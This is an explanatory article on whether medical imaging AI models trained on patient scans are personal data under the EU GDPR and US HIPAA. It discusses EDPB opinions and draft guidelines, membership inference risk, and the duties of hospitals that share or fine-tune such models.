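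National regulators had no common view of how data protection law applies to AI models, so in September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates them. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) leaves regulators to judge each model separately, because parameters can retain information from the training data. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in that data, the likelihood that anyone could extract their personal data from the parameters or obtain it by querying the model is "insignificant".

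The EDPB accepts that a model can be anonymous, but the developer has to show that it is. So Domingo-Ferrer's complaint that European rules treat publishing a model as about as risky as publishing its data is a little too strong.

A regulator checking such a claim would look at how the developer selected the data, whether training used differential privacy and safeguards against overfitting, and how well the model resisted attacks, including membership inference. The EDPB also lists the ratio of training data to parameters, which fits the finding by Knolle and colleagues that larger models exposed more patients. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. A developer with poor records can breach the GDPR's accountability rule even if nobody has attacked the model. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Irish Data Protection Commission's report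 on supervising AI from 2021 to 2025, also has a chapter on documentation.

Regulators may ask for less testing of a model that only a hospital's own staff can use than of one that anyone can download. In either case, a hospital can't meet the standard with an average attack result. In the patient-level audit, attack results were close to guessing overall but near-perfect for a few patients, and the EDPB's condition applies to each of them.

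### What has changed since 2024

The wording of the test is the same, but a court ruling has changed how regulators apply it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*, a dispute over comments that the EU's bank-resolution agency had passed to a consultancy after replacing names with code numbers. As a result, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another.

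The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October 2026, explain this in detail. In one example, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to a research institute. If the institute works independently, the extracts are personal data for it only if the institute itself could identify the patients. If it works on the hospital's behalf, the test is whether the hospital could identify them. Either way, the hospital must tell patients who will receive their data, because that duty depends on whether the data were personal for the hospital when it collected them.

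By the same reasoning, a model could be patient data for the hospital that trained it, which has the scans and the list of patients, but anonymous for a distant clinic that has neither. This distinction is least useful for published models, because information is also personal for its holder if the holder is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who could identify the people in it. The EDPB's list of people to consider includes neighbours, rogue employees, unethical companies and criminals, and any of them can download a public model.

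The European Commission tried to write this relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the package would also have given the Commission powers over how the law treats pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported.

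EU member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position drops the new definition of personal data and keeps the existing one. It would also allow some use of sensitive data for training AI models, with safeguards. That affects whether a hospital may train a model, but not whether the model is patient data. The European Parliament had yet to settle its position, so the amendments were not law.

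### Membership inference under the draft guidelines

The EDPB's draft guidelines set three criteria for anonymous data. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link the data to other information about a person, or draw certain inferences about them. The inference criterion matters most for a classifier, because its parameters are not a set of separate records.

An inference breaks this criterion if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. To check the last point, the EDPB suggests comparing what someone could infer from two versions of the released information, one produced with the person's record and one without. If the inference works only on the version produced with the record, the released information relates to that person. LiRA uses essentially the same comparison, between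 models trained with and without a patient's scan.

Membership inference can break the criterion. In an example from the EDPB, an outsider works out that someone called Alex was included in a supposedly anonymous dataset about members of a rowing club, and so learns that Alex belongs to the club. A diagnostic model that finds pneumonia in a new patient's X-ray does not break the criterion, because it uses what it learned from patients in general.

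If the rowing club were an HIV clinic, the inference would clearly affect the person's interests. This is less clear for a general screening programme, where the attacker learns little that the scan did not already reveal. Failing a criterion also does not settle whether the model is patient data. The holder then has to examine whether anyone could single out a person.

### How the dispute over attacks affects the answer

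The near-perfect scores in the audit by Knolle and colleagues support treating a model as personal data. The EDPB counts an attack as successful even if it works on only one person in a large dataset. If a dataset is anonymous for most people but not for all, the whole dataset is personal data unless the holder handles the anonymous and identifiable records separately. Nobody can split a trained network into parts that came from safe patients and parts that came from exposed ones, so on this reading one identifiable patient is enough to bring the whole model under the GDPR.

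The sceptics can rely on another of the EDPB's examples, in which someone infers the salaries of everyone in a large organisation. The data pass the criterion because only one of the results is reliable and that person can't tell which.

How far this helps a hospital depends on what the attacker can find out about individual patients. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom one in ten was in the training data. For 1% of them the attack AUC is 0.99, and for everyone else the attack only guesses. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the results would be roughly these:

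| Whom the attacker tests | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 people | 7 | 9 | 43% |
| Only the 100 exposed people | 6 | fewer than 1 | 98% |

The distance between the "in" and "out" curves shows how exposed each scan is, so an attacker with a couple of hundred reference models can pick out the exposed people, while one with a single downloaded reference model has no comparable way to do so. A model's legal status may therefore depend on whether training that many reference models is a means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

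Under the court's rulings, a method of identifying someone does not count if it is impossible in practice, if it takes disproportionate time, cost and labour, or if the law forbids it. Jebreel and colleagues rate any attack that needs two or more extra models as high-cost. The EDPB seems unlikely to agree, because it considers most documented techniques feasible on ordinary hardware in a reasonable time. Some attacks on aggregate data need more computing power, but attackers can rent it, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the cost further.

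In its view, the harder part is often getting the additional information, which for a scan classifier means the patient's scan and a supply of similar scans with reliable labels. The sceptics have a stronger legal argument about the difficulty of getting this information than about computing costs.

The EDPB sets no minimum precision for an attack. The attack need only give someone enough confidence, in the circumstances, to treat the person differently. That standard is probably lower than the 95% precision Jebreel and colleagues require. It is unclear whether raising the probability of membership from 1% to 16% would be enough. No court or regulator appears to have decided the question for a diagnostic model.

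The argument that nobody would bother to attack is weak, because the EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motive. A ban in a contract doesn't count as a legal prohibition, though it can support technical measures. Even a ban in law may not be enough if there is evidence that the people concerned would ignore it.

The answer can also change, because anonymous information becomes personal again if attacks improve enough to make identification a real possibility. A hospital can reassess and withdraw a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of a model it has published.

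### Two routes under American law

The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to identifiable health information held by healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that work for them. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, describe its two routes to de-identified data:

| Route | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | Remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, and have no actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone |
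| Expert Determination | Have a qualified expert determine and document that the risk of identification is very small |

Hospitals more often use Safe Harbor, usually on the scans before training. A model's parameters contain no names or record numbers, so on a literal reading the model would pass too. But Tonekaboni and colleagues think a hospital could fail the condition about actual knowledge if there is evidence that its model reproduces patient information or lets someone link records to individuals. They call the law uncertain on this point. The condition also discourages audits, because a hospital that finds exposed patients may lose the protection of Safe Harbor, while one that never looks can say that it knew nothing.

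Expert Determination suits models better than Safe Harbor does. An expert could examine the finished model, the patient-level attack scores and who will have access. But the rule requires a "very small" risk without setting a numerical threshold, so two experts could disagree about the same audit.

Whether membership inference identifies anyone in HIPAA's sense is also debatable, because the attacker already knows whose scan it is. But HIPAA protects the fact that a hospital treated a particular person, and a successful attack can reveal this.

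HIPAA does not restrict what a technology company or a member of the public does with a de-identified model they download. In Europe, if the model is personal data, most organisations that decide how to use it take on duties under the GDPR.

The EU's AI Act adds little on this point. It treats medical software as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment as a medical device, but Tonekaboni and colleagues note that the Act sets no thresholds for memorization or membership inference. The developer of a high-risk system must declare that it complies with data protection law, and regulators may consider that declaration without accepting it as proof.

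### Dataset terms and release checks

Although the law is unsettled, dataset owners have set their own rules. Kiraly and colleagues note that some forbid the release of models trained on their data. PhysioNet, the research archive that hosts MIMIC-CXR, requires users to sign an agreement before downloading the scans. It has also asked researchers to treat models derived from its restricted data as sensitive and to share them through PhysioNet under the same agreement.

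However, anyone can download TorchXRayVision's MIMIC-CXR model from GitHub without signing anything. Such terms bind only the researcher who signed them, so a stranger who later finds the file is not bound.

Some hospitals and public bodies keep records in secure research environments, where researchers can analyse data but can't remove them. Staff check results before researchers can export them. They can check a table for groups so small that a patient might be recognizable, but they can't check a network's parameters in this way. The compression attack by Li, Ayache and Delingette shows that a working model can carry hidden scans out of such an environment, so checking that the model performs as described is not enough.

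Such an environment is, however, a good place to run a membership inference attack, because the staff have the list of training patients and can set aside other patients from the same hospital for comparison, which an outsider can't do. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend membership tests before release, along with attempts to extract training data and tests with planted records. They recommend continuing to test after release, because attacks and uses change. They note that nobody has set clear criteria for when a detected leak requires action.

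### A small hospital that adapts a model and passes it on

Suppose a European university hospital trains a chest X-ray model on 100,000 patients and gives it to a small hospital. The small hospital fine-tunes it on 2,000 patients of its own and gives the result to a group of clinics. Under the GDPR, the assessments would fall roughly as follows:

| Step | Who must assess | What they must assess |
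|---|---|---|
| The university hospital shares its model | University hospital | Whether the small hospital, or anyone who might get the model from it, could identify the university hospital's patients |
| The small hospital accepts the model | Small hospital | Whether the model is personal data in its hands and, if so, whether the university hospital trained it lawfully |
| The small hospital fine-tunes the model | Small hospital | Whether it has a legal basis for using its patients' scans, and whether the new model exposes them |
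| The small hospital passes on the result | Small hospital | Whether the clinics, or anyone after them, could identify patients of either hospital |
| The clinics use the model | Each clinic | The same points as the small hospital when it accepted the original model |

If the small hospital refers patients to the university hospital, it may have scans that the university hospital used for training, and it could use them to test whether those patients are in the training data. A nearby hospital can therefore find it harder than a distant one to argue that the model is anonymous for it, even if it doesn't have the university hospital's patient list.

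If the model isn't anonymous, the small hospital should ask where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found that the developer broke the law. In the 2024 opinion, the EDPB expects a more detailed check when the risks to the original patients are greater. If the university hospital trained the model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to delete the data or even the model. If the model is anonymous, unlawful training does not affect whether its later use is lawful, but the university hospital is still responsible for that training.

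When a vendor does the fine-tuning on the small hospital's instructions, the hospital remains responsible. The vendor is a processor under the GDPR, with duties of its own, and the patient data it handles are personal data for it because they are personal data for the hospital. If the vendor also uses the scans to improve its own products, it may become jointly or separately responsible.

The risk is hardest to assess when the small hospital passes the model on. Only the university hospital can test the model for risks to its own 100,000 patients, so the hospitals' agreement should require the small hospital to send back the fine-tuned model for testing before sharing it with anyone else. A radiologist and a computer scientist who spoke to RSNA also advise looking for privacy risks at the start of a model's life, when safeguards are easier to add.

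The small hospital can avoid most of this difficulty by freezing the base model and training only a small classifier on top. It could then give the clinics just the classifier, and they could get the base model directly from the university hospital. The university hospital would still be responsible for assessing the base model, which was trained on its patients, and the small hospital would need to assess only the classifier, a much smaller file trained on its own patients.
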